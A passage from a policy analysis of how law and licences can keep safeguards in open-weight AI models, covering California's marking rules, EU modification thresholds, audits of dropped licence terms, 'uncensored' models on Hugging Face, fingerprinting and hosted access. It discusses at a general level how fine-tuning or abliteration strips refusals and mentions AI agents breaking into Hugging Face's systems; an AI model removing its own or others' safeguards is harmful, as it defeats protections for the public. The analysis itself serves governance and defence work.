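Kühn is more persuasive in arguing that little was at stake. In its announcement, the coalition named no system whose release the law had prevented, and Kühn maintains that no widely used system is free software. That probably ruled out most practical conflicts while the Act covered only systems with a million users. The argument is weaker now that the threshold is gone, because the Act can apply to small projects under ordinary open licences.

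The coalition's claim that revocation was unnecessary also depended on the threshold. Under the version in force in August, a person who modified a model for a few thousand users did not have to mark anything, and the law reached that person only through the licence. The claim became much stronger once SB 1000 covered everyone who publishes a system.

The final text gives the coalition most of what it wanted, since a developer can now send a notice instead of changing the licence. TechNet, an industry group, had complained in June that the bill left developers to police other people's compliance. Developers still have some of that responsibility under the final text, because they must act on what they know and, if necessary, report a licensee to the state.

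### Sites that host models

Under a separate rule that takes effect on January 1, 2027, a site that lets Californians download a generative system's weights or source code may not "knowingly make available" a system that fails to place the required marks. The legislature added this rule in 2025, and it applies to sites of any size. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a companion law of September 30, 2026 amended only the section on large online platforms, so this rule did not change.

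SB 1000 also left the hosting rule's wording unchanged, but removing the threshold made the rule much broader. Hosts previously had to consider only a few famous generators, and now they must consider hobbyists' image models too. The Build predicts that hosts will filter models automatically, block Californian visitors or require uploaders to certify compliance, because examining every model would take too much work.

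It is also unclear what a host should examine. If a separate step in the program code adds the marks, a file of weights adds none by itself. The host would have to decide whether the "system" is that file or the whole package a user runs.

The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but anyone who has an open-weight model's weights and code can disable the marking. The requirement applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". According to The Build, either this exception excuses open-weight models entirely or the law makes publishing them illegal.

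A reading between these two seems more natural, because "to the extent" suggests a matter of degree. Under it, a developer would have to release the model with marking that works and is as durable as feasible, but would not break the law merely because a determined user could remove the marking. The statute does not settle the question, though, and a cautious host may not want to rely on this milder reading.

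### One fine-tuned image model

Suppose a developer releases an open image model that marks every picture it generates. Priya accepts the licence under her own name, fine-tunes the model on watercolours and posts her version on a hosting site in January 2027. Her version no longer marks its pictures, perhaps because the training damaged a watermark built into the weights or because she left out the program that added the mark. Several hundred people download it, and one of them posts a copy under an invented name on a site abroad.

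| Who | What the Act requires | What limits the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | End Priya's permission or notify her within 72 hours of learning of the change | It need not look for changes |
| Priya, as a licensee | After a notice, repair her version or stop using and sharing it, and report within 96 hours | Without a notice, this duty does not begin |
| Priya, as a developer | Mark the pictures and offer a tool that reads the marks | Marking must be technically feasible |
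| The hosting site | Not offer her version knowingly | It must know that the marking is missing |
| People who use her version privately | Probably nothing, unless they receive a notice | They have not made a system available to the public |
| The anonymous uploader | Probably the same as Priya, if the upload counts as producing a system | Nobody knows who they are |

If the original developer learns of the change at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. If Priya receives a notice at that moment, her report is due by 9 a.m. the following Monday.

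Her own duty to mark the pictures began when she published. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days could in theory cost her $150,000. She must also offer a tool, but she can send users to the original developer's if it meets the Act's requirements and can read her marks.

The procedure works reasonably well when everyone involved can be identified. Even if Priya repairs her version, the several hundred earlier copies stay as they were. With the anonymous upload, there is nobody for the original developer to notify or the Attorney General to sue. The Act covers the foreign site if Californians can download from it, but the state may have no practical way to make the site comply.

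The procedure can also fail before any copies spread, because a developer's duty depends on what it knows. A developer that tests popular derivatives of its model will take on duties it could have avoided by not testing. The Act spares small developers a search they could not carry out, but it also gives large developers a reason not to test.

### Modified models under European law

The coalition pointed to the European Union's approach as an alternative. According to GitHub, the EU's code of practice on transparency considers it enough for open-source developers to tell downstream users about good practice in their documentation. A developer that did this would not have to revoke any licences.

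People who modify a model can have their own duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough threshold for general-purpose models, such as large language models. A modifier becomes the provider of a model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The modifier's duties, which include technical documentation, then cover only the modification.

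A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If a modifier continues training all of a model's weights, N doesn't change, so the modifier needs more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion. The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would be 0.006% of this, and removing refusals with a hundred examples takes far fewer tokens.

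If modifiers don't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ calculations, provided the model lacks the "systemic risk" label that the AI Act gives the most capable ones. The formula gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations for the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning, on a model with 6.9 billion weights, so the threshold is still about 2,700 times higher.

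Fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour therefore uses far less computing than the threshold. A company that spent months teaching a model several new languages would be much more likely to reach it, even if the model still refused the same requests as before. The amount of computing used in retraining is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of whether a safeguard has survived.

Other parts of the AI Act do not use this threshold. Whoever provides a system that generates pictures must mark them, so this duty could apply to Priya if she offered her version in Europe as a working image generator. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, takes over the provider's duties. Whether a modification is substantial depends on its effect on the system's compliance or intended purpose. A lender that retrained such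 a system until it discriminated could become responsible for it, even if the training took only an afternoon.

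## What a licence can reasonably control

Developers who build on AI models often drop the licence terms that came with them. They would have to pass on a preservation term like any other, so how often they drop existing terms gives some idea of how often they would drop this one.

### How often terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data on 1.6 million Hugging Face models and followed the popular ones into about 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, they found that the application's licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. They measured this as follows:

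1. They selected the 9,112 models that more than 20 Hugging Face users had "liked".
2. They searched GitHub for Python files containing a model's full name, and found 1.16 million.
3. A program checked whether the code in each file actually loaded the model, since a name can also appear in a comment.
4. A licence scanner identified the licences in each project.
5. They looked up each pair of licences in a table that lists which ones are compatible.

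The table includes a rule, common in AI-specific licences, that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. Of 362,424 links, 128,568 (35%) failed. In 84.9% of the failures, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one. The remaining failures were about 5% of all links.

The 35.5% figure therefore depends heavily on how one reads AI-specific licences. Two other compatibility tables gave rates of 3.2% and 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that tables designed for ordinary software miss the obligations in AI licences, which is fair, but their own table may overcount breaches. Many applications probably contain only a model's name and download the model from Hugging Face when they run. Their developers don't distribute the weights, so a duty to pass on terms may not apply to them.

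Carelessness seems to explain most of the failures, since the developer could have chosen a compatible licence in 86.4% of them. The audit compared licences without testing any models, and a model may have kept or lost its refusals whether or not the licensing is correct.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the same five researchers later examined compliance with a much easier duty. The MIT, Apache and BSD licences require little more than including the licence text and a copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8% lacked the text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

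Applications on GitHub did far better with their own documents, and 74.2% had both. Habit may explain most of the difference. Programmers on GitHub are used to adding a licence file, while an uploader on Hugging Face can declare a licence in the model page's settings and never add the text. A preservation term is part of that text, so someone who receives a model with a custom licence and no licence file may never see the clause about safeguards.

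Losses also accumulate. If nine out of ten people who passed on a model included its licence, fewer than half of the copies would still have it after being passed on seven times.

### Models that people publish without safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, in the online publication Transformer). The site has more than three million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so about 0.2% have such tags.

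The count could be too high or too low. It leaves out models whose uploaders didn't mention the missing safeguards or didn't know about them, and it probably includes many conversions of the same model. Conversions can easily outnumber real changes. For example, the download page for *GLM-5.3*, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 that store the weights at lower precision. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), examined 8,608 repositories and found a growing number of models with missing safeguards, but the two counts may not be comparable.

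More importantly, not all of the 6,500 stripped models breach a licence, because many leading open-weight models have licences that allow any modification. On August 31, 2026, for instance, a start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed the refusals, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. GLM-5.3's licence does not seem to forbid this. It follows the MIT licence almost word for word and expressly permits fine-tuning and derivative works, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review by an Italian technology firm. The one added condition is that companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially.

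Hugging Face's own rules apply whatever a model's licence permits. Its policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. But as Stokel-Walker points out, a person who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for an attack.

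In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other stripped models from the same uploader, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. The simplest explanation is that it removed the model because of its advertised purpose, not its missing refusals. If so, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

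A host's written rules may be a poor guide to what it does in practice. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, audited "Spaces", the applications that people run on Hugging Face, for tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The site prohibits such images, but only 3% of the audited Spaces had any output moderation, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The nonprofit also set up an image-editing Space that recorded requests without producing pictures. It received 1,081 requests within a week, and 73% were sexual, although its tags did not invite such requests.

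NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. It would then own the main site where people publish modified versions of its models, some of which still come with the 2025 guardrail clause. It could search the site for models that breach the clause and remove them without going to court. But this seems unlikely, because NVIDIA has dropped the clause from its newer licences and Huang, its chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer.

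### How a licensor could find a breach

The easiest evidence to collect is on the model's own page. Uploaders can state which model they started from, and Hugging Face then lists their version under the original. Jewitt and colleagues used these statements to trace the ancestry of models in their 2026 audit. A licensor could do the same, starting with the versions people seem to care about, since only about 8% of the 1.9 million models on the site in August 2025 had received at least one like.

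Testing every listed version of GLM-5.3 on 500 harmful requests would mean grading 20,000 answers. A program could do most of the grading, but running 40 versions of a model with 753 billion weights would need expensive hardware. Searching the listings would also miss any version whose publisher left out the name of the original model.

A fingerprint can help in that case. It is a feature of a model that its derivatives are likely to inherit and that unrelated models are very unlikely to share. Suppose a developer trains its model to give odd, fixed answers to 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving any one of those answers. Retraining may erase some of them, so the developer tests a suspicious model and gets eight matches. If the matches are independent, the probability of eight or more by chance is about:

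C(20, 8) × (1/1000)⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹

C(20, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight prompts from 20. The result is strong evidence that the suspect model descends from the developer's, or perhaps that somebody trained it on that model's answers. A less distinctive fingerprint would be risky at scale. If it wrongly matched one unrelated model in 10,000, a search of three million models would produce about 300 false accusations.

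Someone who knows a fingerprint's secret prompts can retrain the model to stop giving the identifying answers, so a fingerprint needs tamper resistance, as a safeguard does. Like the family-tree methods described earlier, a fingerprint shows only where a model came from.

If a company offers a modified model as an online service without releasing the weights, the licensor can open an account and send test requests. These requests test the whole service, which may include a filter and a hidden system prompt. That is the right thing to test if the licence accepts substitute safeguards. If the licence protects trained refusals, the results can be misleading, because a filter can hide the loss of refusals and a system prompt can make an unmodified model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

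In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) call the tools for checking whether people obey AI licences "severely lacking". Open-source developers rely on code scanners, manual reviews and reports from other users. A scan can show that a project contains licensed code, but may not show what people do with it. McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, watermarks in a model's output and a public place to report violations. They expect small developers to struggle most, since few have the resources to track how other people use their models.

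Their concern is use restrictions, which people can break in private without changing the model. A preservation term is easier to check in one respect. If somebody publishes a model with weakened refusals, anyone with suitable hardware and an agreed test can examine the published file. The licensor would not need to know what any user had done.

### The enforcement record

In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over a responsible-use term. The October 2026 takedown wasn't licence enforcement either, because Hugging Face acted as a host with its own content policy, and GLM-5.3's licence apparently contained no safeguard term for Z.ai to enforce.

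Supporters of ethical licences can cite Creative Commons as a precedent. Mitchell notes in *Ethical Licenses Talking Points* that creators have successfully enforced the Creative Commons licence against commercial use, even though it defines "noncommercial" in a single general sentence. Vague terms can therefore be enforced, but copyright in a photograph or a song is much more secure than copyright in weights.

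For now, a complaint to the host is probably a licensor's most practical remedy. The host has an agreement with the uploader and can remove a file without waiting for a court to decide whether weights have an author. But the host can't do anything about copies people have already downloaded, and it must first agree that the complaint deserves action. Hugging Face can moderate models case by case even when they fall outside its listed categories, so a licensor can't be sure how it will respond.

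### Three tests for a licence term

A term is worth including only if it can change what somebody does. Three questions help to predict whether it will:

- Clarity: can the licensee tell what complies?
- Visibility: can someone else observe a breach?
- Reach: does a remedy reach the person in breach?

The table applies them to eight possible licence terms. It assumes that the developer has a valid claim and that hosts cooperate.

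| Term | Clarity | Visibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what you changed | Yes | Mostly, since a missing notice shows on the model's page | Usually, since the host can remove the page |
| Give a modified model a new name | Yes | Yes, on the model's page | Usually, in the same way |
| Pass on these terms | Yes | Yes, in the published files | Partly, since later users may never see the terms |
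| Run a safety test before release and publish the score | Yes, if the licence supplies the test | Yes, since others can repeat the test | Yes for a company, partly for an anonymous uploader |
| Keep the safeguard or use a substitute | Only if the licence defines an acceptable substitute | On public services, but seldom on internal ones | Yes for a company that runs a service |
| Do not deliberately remove refusals | Mostly | Only if the person admits it or leaves records | Only if someone can identify the person |
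| Keep the model's behaviour unchanged | No | Yes, but chance differences look like breaches | Yes, but mainly for careful licensees |
| Do not weaken refusals in private copies | Yes, if the licence sets a limit | Almost never | Almost never |

Notice, naming and pass-on terms are relatively easy to check because they concern things people publish. They are also the weakest protection, since a model can have an honest notice and a new name and still refuse no requests. Even visible breaches may go uncorrected. In the 2026 audit, 95.8% of the permissively labelled models lacked their licence text, which anyone could have seen, but apparently nobody had made the uploaders add it.

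Requiring a safety test is the most promising of the eight options. It concerns the safeguard itself, and a licensee can find out before release whether the model passes. Reporting a false score is risky for the licensee because anyone who downloads the model can rerun the public part of the test. However, the developer has to supply a decent test, and few now do.

The rule about substitutes works better for models that companies run as a service than for models that people download, because the next user of a downloaded model can leave the substitute out.

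A licence can ban the deliberate removal of ethical constraints. Licensees nearly always know whether they meant to remove something, but it is hard for anyone else to tell unless the uploader advertises it, as thousands now do. If their licences banned removal, many of these uploaders would probably delete the tag that advertises it and keep the model, which would make such models harder for hosts and researchers to find. A developer considering a ban should weigh the gain in compliance against the loss of honest labelling. The ban still seems worthwhile for models that only a few companies are likely to modify, because an employee who finds it in the licence has a good reason to object to a plan to remove the constraints.

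A licence cannot reasonably require a model's behaviour to stay unchanged, because such a term would be unclear. People fine-tune a model in order to change its behaviour, and identical training runs can produce models whose refusal rates differ by many percentage points. A licence also cannot reasonably cover private copies, which the developer cannot see. Such a term would put a student who experiments on a laptop in breach and would do little to deter a criminal. The developer loses little by leaving private copies out, since the requirement to test would apply as soon as the student or the criminal published the model.

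The $10 billion condition in GLM-5.3's licence does well on two of these tests. Few companies are that large, most are easy to identify, and all have money and lawyers. A host of that size could hardly offer GLM-5.3 without Z.ai noticing. The condition is weaker on clarity. A company can easily check its own revenue, but Z.ai decides what the security review covers and how to conduct it, so the company can't tell beforehand what it has to do to pass.

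### Whether ethical terms change behaviour

The case for ethical terms depends more on how people respond to reading them than on lawsuits. Mitchell argues that a licence can attract developers who share a moral concern, and that a project doesn't need many of them, since the typical open project has one developer. Some people and institutions will also follow the terms voluntarily. Mitchell answers the complaint that ethical terms reduce adoption by saying that they are meant to keep unethical users away.

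There is some demand for such terms. People created 308 licences in about 14 months with an online tool from McDuff and colleagues that assembles a Responsible AI License from a menu of clauses. Licences that restrict behaviour covered 12.1% of models in their 2025 analysis, compared with 24% in January 2024. These licences seem to have lost share to permissive ones, although their number probably rose.

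A lawyer's review of Responsible AI Licenses for Sonar, a software company, suggests that licence terms are more likely to influence large companies than criminals. Large companies look for loopholes, but they also want to appear compliant. A ban on giving medical advice would probably have some effect because hospitals and makers of medical devices have compliance teams, while a ban on harassment would probably have none because serial harassers don't read licences. The review recommends leaving criminals mostly to criminal law.

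Terms that require a model to keep its ethical constraints can be useful even though they bind the people least likely to do harm, which is often given as a reason to dismiss ethical terms. Accidental loss of the constraints happens mainly to people with ordinary purposes, and a licence can influence many of them. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot, for example, has no wish to help anyone make a weapon, but it may well weaken the refusals by accident and never check. It also has a compliance team that will run a test if a licence requires one.

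Very large companies may still escape the licence terms. The Sonar review points out that a company with enough money and access to the source code can train a new model from scratch, and it is unclear how the old licence could bind that model. This is a real gap, though the company would then have to create its own safeguards, and would at least know that nobody else had created them.

The 2025 audit offers a little evidence that norms can take hold. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept that kind of licence, compared with 25.3% for copyleft models. Programmers have had decades to learn what the GPL requires. But people who choose copyleft models may already prefer copyleft, and about three-quarters of the applications built on those models still did not keep it.

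### Burdens on people who comply

Licence terms that restrain mainly conscientious people also create the most work for them. A small company that obeys the licence has to read the terms, test its model in several languages and perhaps ask a lawyer about the result, all of which someone who ignores the licence avoids. Compliance is harder when models are combined, because each version of a Responsible AI License can have its own list of forbidden uses. The Sonar review asks whether people can combine models whose lists differ.

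Mitchell puts part of the blame on the companies. Some approve a licence only for every possible use at once, and some of those can't reliably tell what they use software for. Many therefore ban copyleft licences to avoid working out when they must share code. Many of the same companies impose ethical codes on their suppliers. Mitchell also describes a partial remedy from the PolyForm Noncommercial licence, whose "safe harbor" provision lets a charity approve the software for the whole organisation without examining each use. A preservation term could similarly treat any licensee who passed the published test as compliant, regardless of any faults found later.

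Open-source critics object more fundamentally that behavioural terms conflict with the free-software tradition, which holds that people should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. McDuff and colleagues favour behavioural terms but accept that they contradict these freedoms. Mitchell replies that the open-source movement has always allowed some rules with an ethical motive, such as copyleft and the duty to credit authors. That is true, but copyleft resembles a pass-on term, whereas a preservation term rules out some changes altogether.

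Restricting use through a licence lets a private company decide questions of public policy. Legislatures need hundreds of pages for criminal law and product liability, as the Sonar review notes, and a one-page version of the same rules is bound to forbid too much in some places and too little in others. A preservation term makes this problem worse, because the developer's judgement about what a model should refuse would bind everyone who built on it, including people in countries with different laws.

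Mitchell answers that a licence imposes nothing on people who can choose other software or write their own. This is convincing when there are good alternatives, as there are for most of the three million models on Hugging Face, but it would be less so if one model were so much better than the rest that a hospital or a university had no real choice. A critic can reasonably say that Congress should decide which safeguards to require, but until it does, removing the licence term mostly means having no rule. In September 2026, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒.

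A developer can reduce the objection by keeping the list of protected constraints short. Few people would complain about a licence that protects refusals to help make nerve gas, but far more would complain if it protected refusals to discuss politics or sex, where the developer's taste is a poor guide for everyone else.

### Copies for research and defence

Security researchers sometimes need a model that will work with dangerous material. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies. Boudier (2026) reports in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this did not work, and points out that such an analysis involves submitting large volumes of material from a real attack. He advises security teams to prepare an open model that they can run themselves.

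The episode is good evidence for having a model under one's own control. It is weaker evidence for removing refusals, because an unmodified open model may do the job, and weaker still for letting everyone download a model with its refusals removed. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models.

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A developer who makes a tool for removing refusals says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and adds that nobody can control a model after its release. None of them offers figures on who downloads unrestricted models or why, so the dispute is hard to settle.

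Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that although determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, offering the results to everybody is different. A licence could sensibly make the same distinction by allowing private research, letting researchers share the modified models with named colleagues who accept the same terms, and forbidding them from posting the models publicly. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction helped make removal easier, feels "a bit torn" about models with their safeguards removed. Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards. A hospital that needs answers about lethal doses could then get them without also getting a model that explains how to write ransomware.

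Limiting the sharing of stripped copies, those with their ethical constraints removed, to named colleagues will sometimes fail, because one leak is enough to make a copy public. A licence would still be useful if most stripped copies stayed in laboratories, but a developer who considers even one public copy intolerable shouldn't release the weights.

### Hosted access

A company that keeps the weights and sells access to the model relies much less on its contract. If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can close the account that day, without proving that copyright covers weights or persuading a host to help. It can also watch for breaches. Mistral AI, for example, may use automated tools to monitor how people use its products, according to ConductAtlas.

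Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when customers only have hosted access. The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo removed most of its refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But the provider holds both the original and modified weights, so it can test each customer's version before switching it on, add a filter that the customer can't remove, and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous without leaving copies downstream.

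The same control has disadvantages for honest customers, who have to send their data to another company and depend on its judgment of what is safe. Hugging Face tried and failed to use hosted models during an emergency, when it could not easily wait for a provider to make an exception. A provider can also change or retire a model that a customer's work depends on, whereas an open-weight model keeps working for as long as someone has the file.

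A provider that hosts a model can make more specific exceptions than most licences can. It could let a hospital's toxicologists ask about lethal doses from verified accounts, keep every other refusal in place, and end the arrangement if someone shared a password. With open weights, the hospital could set up the same login system, but the developer would have to trust the hospital to keep it running.
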